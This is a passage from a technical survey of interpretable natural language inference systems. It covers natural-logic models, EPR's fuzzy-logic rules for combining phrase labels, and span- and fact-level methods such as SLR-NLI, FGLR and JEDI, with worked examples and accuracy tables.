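Two neural systems were built to do this anyway. *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes one that works with single words. It uses attention, a set of weights that spreads each hypothesis word's match over several premise words, and then predicts a probability for each relation the word might have. Projection and joining operate on these probabilities, so the error on the sentence label can pass back through them to the word relations.

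Training increases the total probability of all sequences of relations that lead to the correct sentence label, even though many of them are wrong. For a contradiction, a sequence with alternation on any one word and equivalence on all the others produces the correct label. Feng, Yang and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, blame this training objective for encouraging false explanations. The 2020 model's word relations also match human annotation poorly.

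The phrases in the 2022 system are noun phrases and the stretches of words between them. GPT-2, an early language model, processes the premise and then the hypothesis from left to right, and a small network predicts one of five relations for each hypothesis phrase. The relation for a phrase therefore can't depend on later words. There are five relations because the designers merged negation with alternation and dropped cover as too rare. A ready-made parser supplies the projections, and a fixed table specifies how to join the relations.

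For the premise "The child does not love sports" and the hypothesis "The kid doesn't like table tennis", the correct relations are equivalence between "the child" and "the kid", equivalence between "love" and "like", and reverse entailment between "sports" and "table tennis". "Not" turns the reverse entailment into forward entailment. The three relations then combine into forward entailment, so the sentence label is entailment.

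The system learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out a sequence of relations and receives a reward or penalty depending on the result. A correct sentence label earns each phrase a reward of 1. A wrong one costs the last phrase 1, the phrase before it a half, and so on back. Correct sequences are rare at first, so the designers added a step they call introspective revision, which repairs sequences during training:

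1. WordNet, a database of word meanings, suggests relations for individual phrases. It might suggest that "the child" and "the kid" are equivalent.
2. The program tries up to three suggestions, starting with the one the model finds most probable. If a change produces the correct sentence label, it keeps the change with a probability of 80%. Otherwise it still may keep the change, and is likelier to do so the more probable the model finds the new relation compared with the old one.
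3. If the sentence label is still wrong, the program tries every possible change to a single relation and keeps the most probable one that corrects the label, preferring those that WordNet also suggested.

The model then learns from both the original and the repaired sequence. To train it on reverse entailment, Feng and colleagues also swapped the premise and hypothesis of entailment pairs and rewarded the model only if it arrived at that label.

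Every model below was trained on SNLI. HELP, MED and MoNLI test monotonicity with pairs of sentences that differ by one edit, and about half the examples are downward monotone. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | SNLI | HELP | MED | MoNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 89.5 | 52.1 | 44.8 | 57.5 |
| 2020 word-level model | 81.2 | 58.2 | 52.4 | 76.8 |
| 2022 model | 87.5 | 65.9 | 66.7 | 87.8 |
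| 2022 model without revision | 87.6 | 62.1 | 60.7 | 74.4 |
| 2022 model without swapped pairs | 87.8 | 59.6 | 54.7 | 74.7 |

(Wu and colleagues measured 79.9% on SNLI for the 2020 model, using a trained copy from its designers.)

The 2022 model scores two points lower than plain GPT-2 on SNLI but 14 to 30 points higher on the monotonicity tests. Its SNLI score is about the same as the 87.6% of EPR's most accurate version, although the two use different language models. A richer set of relations therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy.

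The last two rows support Wu and colleagues' second reason. Removing the swapped pairs lowered the MED score by 12 points, and removing revision lowered the MoNLI score by 13. Sentence labels alone were not enough to teach the relations well. Neither change lowered SNLI accuracy, so a designer who looked only at SNLI would have missed these losses.

Some of the gain comes from the parser, since the model never has to learn what "not" or "every" does. But giving ordinary models the same information didn't help them. In another test, Feng and colleagues trained models on some combinations of quantifiers and word replacements and tested them on others. BERT scored 69.2% alone and 65.4% with the parser's output, while the 2022 model scored 95.1%. The 2022 model's score fell to about 61% when both sentences began with an extra adverb or a phrase such as "near the shore".

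### Natural logic in recent systems

Fact-checking systems have kept the larger set of relations. ProoFVer, a system from 2022, rewrites a claim step by step into the evidence and attaches a natural-logic relation to each step. The sequence of relations alone then determines whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it open. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls such an explanation faithful by construction, because the verdict follows mechanically from the proof that the reader sees. But *TabVer* (2024), which adds arithmetic so that natural logic can check claims against tables, says that its proofs don't fully explain how the system produced them. EPR has the same gap between its induction rule and its phrase labels.

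Zero-NatVer, introduced in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024), needs no training examples with proofs, whereas ProoFVer needed 145,000. It has a language model cut the claim into pieces and find the matching evidence for each. It then asks the model ten yes-or-no questions per relation, such as whether one phrase is a paraphrase of the other. Zero-NatVer uses every relation except cover.

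With Llama3-8B, a small model, Zero-NatVer averaged 59.9% on four English datasets. Asking the same model directly for a verdict averaged 62.7%, although Zero-NatVer did better on two of the four. The phrases alone were often not enough to judge how they were related. Comparing "was published before" with two dates requires information about which book each date belongs to. The matching step therefore passes on a hint about whether the evidence supports or refutes the phrase, and accuracy fell by almost seven points when Strong and colleagues removed this hint. The hint limits which relations the system considers, but it doesn't appear in the proof shown to readers.

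*Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) keeps three labels but handles the logic separately. It translates each sentence into a logical formula over short statements such as "dog chase cat". "No cute dog chases a cat" becomes "not (cute dog and dog chase cat)". A neural network links each statement in the hypothesis to one in the premise, as an entailment or a contradiction, or leaves it unlinked. A logic solver then computes the sentence label. The links don't have to account for negation because it is already in the formula.

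The network learns the links from sentence labels alone. On SNLI the system reaches 78.2%, compared with 51.9% for an earlier version whose links were not trained. A network of the same type that reads the whole sentences reaches 85.2%. On MNLI the system trails the whole-sentence network by about 18 points. Feng and Bikakis examined 2,000 errors and found that the formulas had lost or distorted some meaning in about two thirds of them.

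This method also lacks a label for reverse entailment, and moving negation into a formula doesn't make up for it. "No animal runs" entails "No dog runs", and proving it requires the fact that a running dog is a running animal. This fact goes from the hypothesis to the premise, but the links only go from premise to hypothesis. Feng and Bikakis acknowledge that their links can't express reverse entailment, which some inferences under negation need.

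### EPR's phrase classifier

EPR assigns its three labels with a small neural network. For a premise phrase with vector p and a hypothesis phrase with vector h, the input is four vectors placed end to end:

[p ; h ; |p − h| ; p ∘ h]

The third is the absolute difference between p and h, and the fourth is their product, both taken at each position. If p were (0.9, 0.2) and h were (0.7, −0.4), the difference would be (0.2, 0.6) and the product (0.63, −0.08). In EPR, p and h each have 768 numbers when the model uses only local or only global features and 1,536 when it uses both, so the full input has up to 6,144.

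The difference and the product help the network compare the phrases, but they stay the same when the phrases swap places. The label can change, because "a dog" entails "an animal" but "an animal" is neutral towards "a dog". The network can learn the direction of entailment only from p and h themselves.

Its output is a score z for each label. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

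P(label) = exp(z of that label) / sum of exp(z) over all three labels

Scores of 2 for entailment, 1 for contradiction and 0 for neutral would give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. EPR's explanations show the most probable label for each pair. In Wu and colleagues' examples, "three young boys" entails "the boys", "playing" contradicts "asleep", and "on a concrete boardwalk" is neutral towards "near the beach". EPR also labels "looking" as neutral towards "admiring". In natural logic the relation would be reverse entailment, since people who admire a photograph are looking at it.

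The classifier depends heavily on the phrases it saw in training. When Wu and colleagues applied a version trained on SNLI to MNLI, it labelled the unfamiliar phrases poorly, so they trained a separate version for MNLI.

For an unaligned phrase, the second vector represents an artificial empty phrase called EMPTY. This vector starts as random numbers and is trained with the rest of the network. The premise and hypothesis have separate EMPTY vectors, so the classifier can learn to treat extra phrases differently depending on which sentence they are in. For the premise "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach" and the hypothesis "There is only one dog at the beach", the classifier labels the unaligned "running" as entailment, which is correct because the hypothesis leaves out that detail.

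With local vectors, however, the label of an unaligned phrase can't depend on the rest of the sentence. If "in the market" is neutral when a hypothesis adds it to "People are shopping", it must also be neutral when added to "Nobody is shopping", where the correct label is entailment. Global vectors could correct this.

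## Computing the sentence label from phrase labels with fuzzy logic

EPR's classifier returns three probabilities for each phrase pair, and fixed rules turn them into one label for the two sentences. Wu and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, starting from the definition of the task:

- The sentence label is entailment if every pair is an entailment, counting each unaligned phrase and its empty partner as a pair.
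- It is contradiction if at least one aligned pair is a contradiction.
- It is neutral if at least one pair is neutral, aligned or not, and no aligned pair is a contradiction.

### The rules as formulas

These rules work on definite labels, but a neural network learns through small adjustments, and a small change in a probability usually leaves the definite label as it was. EPR therefore expresses the rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Wu describes fuzzy logic as a relaxation of formal logic. "Not" becomes 1 minus the degree of truth, "at least one" becomes the highest degree among the candidates, and "every" becomes a kind of product. If Eₖ, Cₖ and Nₖ are the probabilities for pair k, and there are n pairs, the scores are:

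S(E) = (E₁ · E₂ · … · Eₙ)^(1/n), over all pairs

S(C) = max Cₖ, over the aligned pairs only

S(N) = max Nₖ · (1 − S(C)), with the maximum over all pairs

The entailment formula is a geometric mean, the nth root of a product of n numbers. The three scores don't add up to 1, so EPR divides each by their sum to get probabilities.

The fishing pair shows how this works. The phrase probabilities below are invented for illustration.

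| Premise phrase | Hypothesis phrase | E | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| several men | one man | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| pull in a fishing net | holding the net | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| helping each other | EMPTY | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

- S(E) is the cube root of 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.034, which is 0.324.
- S(C) is the larger of 0.90 and 0.05, which is 0.90.
- S(N) is 0.15 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.015.

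The sum is 1.239, so the probabilities are about 0.26 for entailment, 0.73 for contradiction and 0.01 for neutral. EPR labels the pair a contradiction.

### Why a geometric mean

Fuzzy logic has several versions of "and". Rinaldi and Serafini (2026) list three standard ones in *sLTN*, a software library that combines logic with neural networks. These three versions give very different entailment scores for the fishing pair.

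| Version of "and" | Calculation | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smallest value | 0.05 |
| Product | all values multiplied | 0.034 |
| Łukasiewicz | the sum minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative | 0 |
| EPR's geometric mean | nth root of the product | 0.324 |

The product is the traditional choice. It would give the fishing pair a contradiction probability of 95% and an entailment probability of only 4%, which is clearly better than what EPR computes. Wu and colleagues rejected the product because it made the entailment score too small compared with the other two, which caused difficulties in training.

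Suppose an untrained classifier gives every label a probability of one third. For three aligned pairs, the product gives entailment a score of 1/27, or about 0.04, while contradiction scores 0.33 and neutral 0.22. Entailment therefore starts with 6% of the total probability, and with six pairs it would start with 0.2%. The geometric mean is one third for any number of pairs. The problem remains after training. Ten pairs that are each 80% likely to be entailments have a product of 0.11 and a geometric mean of 0.80.

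The drawback is that one bad pair no longer rules out entailment. A near-certain contradiction between "several men" and "one man" still leaves entailment with a quarter of the probability. Adding a fourth pair that matches perfectly (E = 1) would raise the entailment score from 0.324 to 0.43, although that pair has no bearing on the number of men. In a standard fuzzy "and", combining a value with 1 leaves the value unchanged.

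This can change the sentence label. Suppose five aligned pairs each have probabilities of (0.90, 0.04, 0.06), and the hypothesis adds a phrase with (0.25, 0.05, 0.70). The classifier labels the added phrase neutral, so the sentence label should be neutral under the rules as stated in words. But the entailment score is 0.73 and the neutral score is 0.67, so EPR predicts entailment. With two aligned pairs instead of five, it would predict neutral. A reader who sees only the phrase labels and the rules can't predict this difference.

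Part of the problem with the fishing pair is that the neutral formula contains the factor 1 − S(C) and the entailment formula doesn't. In strict logic, the entailment formula wouldn't need this factor, because if all the phrase pairs are entailments, none is a contradiction. But the factor does make a difference when the entailment score is a geometric mean. Multiplying that score by it would lower entailment's share for the fishing pair from 26% to about 3%.

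### Which phrases learn from a sentence label

EPR minimises the cross-entropy of the sentence label, −log P(correct label). For the fishing pair, this loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.32. If the correct label were entailment, the loss would be 1.34. The loss contains no phrase labels, so training works backwards through the fuzzy logic formulas to find how a small change in each phrase probability would reduce it. The formulas therefore determine which phrase pairs receive a learning signal.

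With a geometric mean, every pair receives a training signal. The signal's effect on a pair's entailment score (the z that enters the softmax) is proportional to 1 − Eₖ, so it is strongest for the pairs with the lowest Eₖ. If the correct label for the fishing pair were entailment, the values of 1 − Eₖ would be 0.95 for the men, 0.20 for the net and 0.15 for the unaligned phrase. Rinaldi and Serafini warn that the gradient of a geometric mean can become very large when one of its inputs is close to zero, but in EPR the softmax cancels this effect.

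A maximum passes a training signal only to the pair with the highest value. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) calls this "single-passing". When the correct label is contradiction, EPR raises the contradiction probability of the aligned pair where it is already highest. The other pairs receive a signal from the entailment formula, which pushes them away from entailment without favouring contradiction over neutral. The neutral formula also contains a maximum, so it pushes the pair with the highest neutral probability away from neutral.

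An early mistake can therefore reinforce itself. Suppose that, early in training, the classifier scores the net pair as slightly more contradictory than the men pair. The table shows the effect of one training step on the fishing pair. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the unaligned phrase and adjusts the scores of each pair directly, with a step size of 1.

| Pair | Before (E, C, N) | After (E, C, N) |
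|---|---|---|
| several men / one man | 0.35, 0.32, 0.33 | 0.31, 0.34, 0.35 |
| pull in a fishing net / holding the net | 0.31, 0.35, 0.34 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |

The sentence label is now more likely to be correct, but for the wrong reason. The difference in contradiction probability has grown from 0.03 to 0.24, so the next step on this example will select the net pair again. The men pair has moved towards neutral.

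The real network uses the same weights for all phrase pairs, so other examples, such as entailments about people holding nets, can correct the mistake. The mistake is more likely to last when a phrase is rare or occurs mostly in contradictions, as "sleeping" does in SNLI.

Researchers know this problem from multiple-instance learning, where a label applies to a collection of items and is positive if at least one item is. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) describes training through a maximum as unstable and sensitive to the starting weights, because each early update depends on a single, more or less random item. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) raises the same objection. EPR's accuracy doesn't show this instability, since its standard deviation was half a point or less over five runs with different starting weights. But we would also expect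 stable accuracy if every run learned the same wrong pairs.

One of two alternatives to the maximum is "noisy-or", which computes the probability that at least one item is positive if the items are independent: 1 − (1 − C₁)(1 − C₂)…. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) points out that every item can receive a signal with noisy-or. In the example above, the two pairs would have received almost equal signals. However, small probabilities add up. Ten aligned pairs with a contradiction probability of 0.10 each would give a sentence score of 0.65, whereas the maximum is 0.10.

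The other is the power mean, ((C₁ᵖ + … + Cₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p), which is an ordinary average when p is 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. Rinaldi and Serafini suggest starting with a low p and raising it during training. EPR could then spread the training signal across the phrases while their labels are still close to random, and later concentrate it on the highest-scoring ones. But a low p also weakens real contradictions. At p = 2, the contradiction score of the fishing pair would fall from 0.90 to 0.64.

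The maximum also has an advantage when only a few words matter. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), on detecting false statements by language models, shows that averaging dilutes the training signal in such cases, while taking the maximum doesn't. This applies to contradictions, since Wu found that contradictory sentences typically contain only one or a few contradictory phrase pairs. The maximum therefore suits a trained model better than one in the first stages of training.

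### Why an unaligned phrase can't contradict

EPR leaves unaligned phrases out of the contradiction score. Wu and colleagues argue that if a phrase is unaligned, the other sentence lacks the corresponding information, so there is nothing for the phrase to conflict with. The exclusion also prevents the classifier from learning to predict contradiction from an unaligned "sleeping" in the hypothesis without using the premise, though it can still learn to do this when "sleeping" is aligned.

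The argument is right for phrases that have no counterpart, but EPR aligns each phrase with at most one other. Take the premise "A man is sleeping on a couch" and the hypothesis "A man is sleeping on a couch and cooking dinner". "Cooking" conflicts with "is sleeping" in the premise, but that phrase is already aligned with the identical phrase in the hypothesis, so "cooking" stays unaligned. Unless it mislabels another pair, EPR can at best predict neutral.

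The exclusion also leaves a gap in the rules. The classifier has the same three outputs for unaligned phrases as for aligned ones, so it can label an unaligned phrase a contradiction. If it does so and all the other pairs are entailments, none of the three rules applies, even though the formulas still return the label with the highest score.

### When one phrase is wrong

Under the contradiction rule, one wrong phrase label can decide the sentence label. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, measured the effect with definite labels instead of fuzzy ones. A program split each SNLI hypothesis into simple facts, ordinary NLI models classified each fact against the premise, and the same three rules combined the results. The most accurate model's accuracy fell from 92.4% on whole sentences to 91.7% on the combined labels. The drop is small partly because 89% of the hypotheses contained only one fact,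 so there was nothing to combine. When a hypothesis contained several facts, the strict rules missed many entailments and produced too many contradictions.

Huang got more balanced results by adding up the probabilities of all the facts and choosing the label with the highest total. This tolerates single errors, but it also overrules real contradictions that appear in only one fact. For the phrases of the fishing pair, the totals are 1.70 for entailment and 0.97 for contradiction, so the resulting label is wrong. EPR's formulas are a compromise in which one phrase pair is enough for a contradiction, but entailment is averaged over the pairs.

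### What the formulas assume about independence

Multiplying the probabilities of several events gives their joint probability only if the events are independent. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) likewise states that the product version of fuzzy logic coincides with probability theory when all events are independent. Phrases in the same sentence are seldom independent. For example, if the two fishing sentences described different boats, neither the men nor the nets would correspond.

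If two phrase pairs are each 80% likely to be entailments, the chance that both are is between 60% and 80%, and it is 64% if they are independent. The geometric mean is 80%, which is the right probability only if either both pairs are entailments or neither is. For the fishing pair, the geometric mean is 0.324, but the chance that all three phrase pairs are entailments can't exceed 0.05, the chance for the pair about the men, whatever we assume about how the pairs are related. S(E) is better understood as a measure of how well the phrases match overall, with extra weight on the worst matches.

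The neutral formula multiplies a neutral probability by the chance of no contradiction as if the two were independent, but both can come from the same phrase pair, where neutral already excludes contradiction. Suppose the sentences have only one phrase pair, and the classifier gives it probabilities of 0.20 for entailment, 0.38 for contradiction and 0.42 for neutral. Neutral is the most probable label for the pair, so the sentence label should also be neutral. But the neutral score is 0.42 × 0.62 = 0.26, which is less than the 0.38 for contradiction, so EPR predicts contradiction. This happens only when the classifier gives no label a high probability.

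An exact calculation would need a probability for every combination of phrase labels, and ten pairs have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. According to *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025), this kind of growth is why probabilistic logic takes more computation than fuzzy logic.

### Fuzzy logic on whole sentences

EPR's formulas build on an earlier system that applied similar logic to whole sentences. Karimi, Mai and Henderson (2019), in *Learning Entailment-based Sentence Embeddings from Natural Language Inference*, turn each sentence into a vector in which every number is the probability that the sentence makes some piece of information known. The premise entails the hypothesis if it makes known everything that the hypothesis does:

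P(entailment) = Π (1 − (1 − yₖ) · xₖ), multiplied over all positions k

Here yₖ belongs to the premise and xₖ to the hypothesis. A factor is close to zero only when the hypothesis contains something that the premise lacks. For contradiction, half of each vector represents what is known to be true and the other half what is known to be false. Two sentences contradict each other if something is true in one and false in the other. A noisy-or combines the positions. The neutral score is what remains after the entailment and contradiction scores.

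A product over a long vector shrinks even faster than one over a few phrases, so the system uses its logarithm. *logLTN* (2023) also recommends logarithms to keep a long product from becoming too small for the computer to represent. Unlike EPR's root, a logarithm preserves the effect of a single bad factor, but it gives negative numbers, which EPR couldn't simply divide by a sum. Karimi and colleagues instead feed the logarithm and four other scores into a trained classifier with 18 parameters.

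The system reached 83.5% on SNLI, compared with 84.8% for a version that replaced the scores with a network of 2.4 million parameters. The trained classifier used the scores as intended, with large positive weights from the entailment score to the entailment label and from the contradiction score to the contradiction label. After training on MNLI, the system beat the ordinary version on five of eleven other datasets and lost on five.

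The system explains little to a reader, though, because a position in the vector doesn't correspond to any words. It might show that position 212 is true in one sentence and false in the other, but not that "several men" conflicts with "one man". Wu and colleagues applied the system's idea to phrases, so a person can check the formulas' inputs.

Later systems have made different choices. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026), which adds fuzzy reasoning to language models, keeps the plain product because it combines nested quantifiers, and each additional quantifier should lower the score. Feng and Bikakis leave the final step to a logic solver. Wu suggested that a future version of EPR could learn its formulas from data. That might remove some of the mismatches between the formulas and the rules stated in words, but a reader would then have to check the learned formulas as well as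 the phrase labels.

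## Models that judge spans one by one and apply fixed rules

SLR-NLI, the system of Stacey and colleagues, divides only the hypothesis into spans and compares each span with the whole premise. Because it doesn't pair phrases, it avoids the pairing errors that EPR can't correct through training. When the hypothesis adds "and cooking dinner" to "A man is sleeping on a couch", SLR-NLI can mark the addition as a contradiction, which EPR can't do because it pairs phrases one to one. SLR-NLI doesn't divide the premise, so extra detail there, such as "helping each other", never receives a label.

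### Spans and their combinations

SLR-NLI finds noun phrases with spaCy, as EPR does, but keeps every word. Each span runs from the end of one noun phrase to the end of the next, and the last span covers any words after the final noun phrase. SLR-NLI therefore keeps the "not" in "The dog is not brown", while EPR's rules would drop it.

In Stacey and colleagues' example, the premise describes a man in a black wetsuit who is leaving the water. The hypothesis, "a man in a wetsuit walks out of the water carrying a surfboard", has four basic spans: "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". Some meanings extend over more than one span, so SLR-NLI also adds every run of two or three neighbouring spans, such as "a man in a wetsuit", for a total of nine. BERT then takes the premise and one span at a time as input, with the rest of the hypothesis masked, and produces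 a vector h for each span.

### Two detectors instead of three labels

Two small networks read each vector. One detects contradiction and the other detects neutral spans, and each returns a score between 0 and 1:

a = σ(W₂ · tanh(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each detector learns its own W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. Neither detector scores entailment, so a span counts as entailed if both scores are 0.5 or lower.

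Like EPR, SLR-NLI learns from sentence labels alone. Its span loss compares the highest score in the hypothesis with a target y:

span loss = (max a − y)²

The sentence label sets the target for each detector.

| Sentence label | Target for the contradiction detector | Target for the neutral detector |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 1 |
| Contradiction | 1 | none |

If the target for the highest score is 0, all the scores must be low, which is right for an entailment because no span in one may be neutral or contradictory. Only one score has to be high to meet a target of 1.

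The cell is empty because SLR-NLI doesn't train the neutral detector on contradictions, since that label doesn't show whether any span is neutral. Suppose the hypothesis began with "a woman" instead of "a man". The sentence label would be contradiction, but "carrying a surfboard" would still be neutral, so a target of 0 for the neutral detector would be wrong. A target of 1 would be wrong for contradictions that contain no neutral span.

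The span loss has the same weakness as EPR's contradiction score, since only the highest-scoring span receives a training signal. A second loss gives every span a signal. It scales the detector's scores to add up to 1, uses them as weights to average another set of span scores, and compares the average with the same target. Stacey and colleagues found that this sentence-level loss improved the span decisions. They discard the averaged score at test time because it combines all the spans and can't show which one determined the prediction.

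### The surfboard example

At test time, the rules are the ones EPR states in words. If any contradiction score is above 0.5, the sentence label is contradiction. If not, but any neutral score is above 0.5, the label is neutral. Otherwise, the label is entailment. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Span | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| a man | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| in a wetsuit | 0.03 | 0.06 |
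| walks out of the water | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| carrying a surfboard | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| walks out of the water carrying a surfboard | 0.08 | 0.88 |

The sentence label is neutral because no span has a contradiction score above 0.5 and two spans have neutral scores above 0.5. The explanation shows only the shorter of these two spans, "carrying a surfboard", because the longer one contains it.

If this were a training example, the span losses would add up to (0.92 − 1)² + (0.10 − 0)², or about 0.016. If the correct label were entailment, they would add up to 0.92² + 0.10², or about 0.86. If it were contradiction, only the contradiction detector would contribute to the loss, which would be (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and the surfboard's neutral score would not change.

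Unlike in EPR, well-matched phrases can't override a span above the threshold, so a reader can work out the sentence label exactly from the span labels. However, one span wrongly scored above the threshold is enough to make the sentence label wrong.

By default, SLR-NLI tends to rely on the longer, combined spans rather than the shorter ones, which makes its explanations vague. When Stacey and colleagues hid all the combined spans in 10% of the training examples, sentence accuracy didn't change, but the span labels agreed better with human highlights.

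### What the method costs in accuracy

Dividing the hypothesis into spans barely lowers accuracy on short captions. On SNLI, SLR-NLI labels 90.33% of the test pairs correctly, against 90.77% for an ordinary BERT that processes both sentences whole. On SICK, a smaller dataset whose sentence pairs often differ in only one or two places, SLR-NLI scores 85.43% and BERT 85.52%.

Stacey and colleagues list EPR's accuracy on SNLI as 84.53%, nearly six points below SLR-NLI, but that version of EPR used a language model that was not fine-tuned. With fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues report 87.56%. SLR-NLI also fine-tunes its language model, so the fairer comparison uses this figure, which puts EPR just under three points behind. Wu and colleagues estimate that phrasal reasoning lowers EPR's accuracy by two to four points compared with similar models that don't explain their answers.

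Stacey and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in accuracy to their training method. Another likely reason is that BERT processes the span and the premise together and can compare them word by word, whereas EPR computes vectors for each sentence separately and then compares them.

They also expected that a model forced to learn about spans would make better use of a small training set. After training on only 1,000 SNLI examples, their system scored 57.05% on the mismatched MNLI set, against BERT's 49.17%, and 54.76% on the matched set, against BERT's 48.46%. Both scored about 74% on SNLI.

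These gains come from SLR-NLI-eSNLI, a variant that, unlike BERT, also trains on human highlights. It gives a span the sentence's label if the span contains all the words that an e-SNLI annotator highlighted in the hypothesis. But the highlights can't fully explain the gains, because SICK has none, and plain SLR-NLI still beat BERT when trained on 1,000 SICK examples, scoring 47.85% on mismatched MNLI compared with BERT's 40.90%.

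Span labels can also reveal errors that don't show up in accuracy figures because the sentence label is correct. For example, Stacey and colleagues noticed that SLR-NLI sometimes marks "a man" as entailed when the premise mentions a tattooed basketball player without stating the player's gender.

### Dividing the premise changes the rules

Premises in SNLI are image captions of about 13 words, but those in ANLI, a dataset written to fool strong models, have about 54 (Popovič and Färber, 2025, *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*). When the premise is that long, knowing which span of the hypothesis failed is less helpful, because the reader must still search a paragraph for the reason.

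Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023), in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, therefore reversed the method. Their system, FGLR (Fact-Generated Logical Reasoning), uses GPT-3 to rewrite the premise as a list of short facts, then compares each fact with the whole hypothesis. In one example, the premise is a short history of a Canadian newspaper and the hypothesis is "Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the Ottawa Sun in the late nineties". FGLR labels one fact, that this company acquired the paper in 1988, as a contradiction. It labels the others as neutral, including the fact that the *Ottawa Sun* is a tabloid.

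SLR-NLI's rules would fail here. The fact that the paper is a tabloid is neutral towards almost any hypothesis, so if one neutral fact could make the sentence label neutral, hardly any pair would be an entailment. The premise has to support every part of a hypothesis, because the hypothesis claims them all, but a single fact in the premise can be enough evidence.

| Sentence label | Hypothesis divided (SLR-NLI) | Premise divided (FGLR) |
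|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | at least one span contradicts the premise | at least one fact contradicts the hypothesis |
| Entailment | no span is contradictory or neutral | no fact contradicts the hypothesis and at least one entails it |
| Neutral | no span is contradictory and at least one is neutral | no fact contradicts or entails the hypothesis |

FGLR uses neutral as the default label instead of entailment, which is the default in SLR-NLI. It therefore replaces SLR-NLI's neutral detector with an entailment detector, which it doesn't train on contradiction examples. Training is otherwise mostly the same as in SLR-NLI, with a loss on the highest score.

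The new entailment rule is weaker than the old one, because a premise can entail a hypothesis through two facts that are each insufficient. In one example, the hypothesis is "The album hit number 23 in 1992". One fact gives the release date, November 1992, and another gives the chart position. Neither entails the hypothesis alone. To get round this, FGLR shows GPT-3 the hypothesis at test time and asks for one more fact that would help to check it. GPT-3 answers with a sentence that contains both the date and the position. (Even this sentence leaves open when the album peaked.)

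With DeBERTa-base, a fairly small language model, FGLR gets 60.7% on ANLI, compared with 58.5% for the plain model. Without the extra fact, FGLR gets 58.4%. Its whole advantage therefore comes from a step that the explanation doesn't cover, in which GPT-3 reads the hypothesis and decides what is relevant.

Missing facts also distort training. Stacey and colleagues checked the facts for 100 validation examples and found that no single fact truly implied the hypothesis in 21% of cases, or in 46% without the extra fact, which FGLR doesn't use in training. The training rule still requires at least one fact to entail the hypothesis whenever the sentence label is entailment. This probably explains why FGLR often labels a fact as entailment when the fact only makes the hypothesis likely.

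### JEDI: spans in place of generated facts

A language model can make up facts when it lists those in a premise, and running it for every premise takes a lot of computation. Popovič and Färber avoid both problems with JEDI (Joint Encoder for Decomposition and Inference), which marks facts as spans in the premise. An encoder processes the premise and hypothesis together once. JEDI then predicts which words are likely to begin a fact, pairs each with possible end words, keeps the likely spans, and labels each span by whether it entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the hypothesis.

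JEDI needs marked spans to learn from, and no dataset had them. Popovič and Färber made synthetic ones in several steps:

1. They gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and asked it to highlight the passages that supported or contradicted the hypothesis. Pairs labelled neutral got no highlights.
2. They trained a smaller model to mark such passages word by word.
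3. They gave this smaller model each of FGLR's generated facts as if it were a hypothesis. The words it marked in the premise became the span for that fact.
4. They threw away any fact for which it marked nothing, since GPT-3 might have invented it.

They chose the language model and the prompt by testing 15 models and 20 prompts on 100 examples they had annotated by hand. The chosen model's highlights overlapped with theirs by 69% on average, measured as the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked.

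Because Qwen saw the correct label, it only had to justify the answer. This makes the task easier, but JEDI therefore learns from justifications written after the fact. JEDI's span labels no longer come from sentence labels alone, so it loses the weak supervision that Wu and colleagues considered most important.

JEDI's training rules follow FGLR's. If the sentence label is neutral, every span is neutral. If it is entailment, the highlighted spans entail the hypothesis and the rest are neutral. For a contradiction, JEDI trains only on the highlighted spans, because other facts in the premise may well be consistent with the hypothesis. At test time, JEDI predicts entailment or contradiction only if a classifier that reads the whole input also agrees.

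The table gives percent accuracy on ANLI for two sizes of the DeBERTa language model. The two "sentences" rows are for versions of FGLR and JEDI that split the premise into its sentences.

| System | What it divides | DeBERTa-base | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DeBERTa | nothing | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| SLR-NLI | hypothesis, into spans | 53.0 | 64.1 |
| JEDI | premise, into spans | 57.0 | 65.6 |
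| FGLR | premise, into generated facts | 60.7 | 67.7 |
| FGLR variant | premise, into sentences | 59.1 | 67.5 |
| JEDI variant | premise, into sentences | 59.4 | 67.9 |

With the larger model, every system that divides its input scores 0.2 to 4 points below the plain one, and SLR-NLI loses the most. Because of memory limits, Stacey and colleagues trained the larger SLR-NLI without the examples that had more than ten spans, about 11% of the total. This can't be the main cause of its lower score, since the smaller version left out only 0.02% and fell even further behind.

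Dividing the premise into sentences takes the least work, since it needs no generated facts or extracted spans. But a sentence often contains several facts, so the explanation is less precise. FGLR loses only a little accuracy on ANLI, but the difference varies on other datasets. On RTE, an older dataset that none of these systems trained on, FGLR with the larger model scores 82.0%, compared with 90.4% for plain DeBERTa. On WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles, FGLR scores higher, with 77.0% compared with 68.9%.

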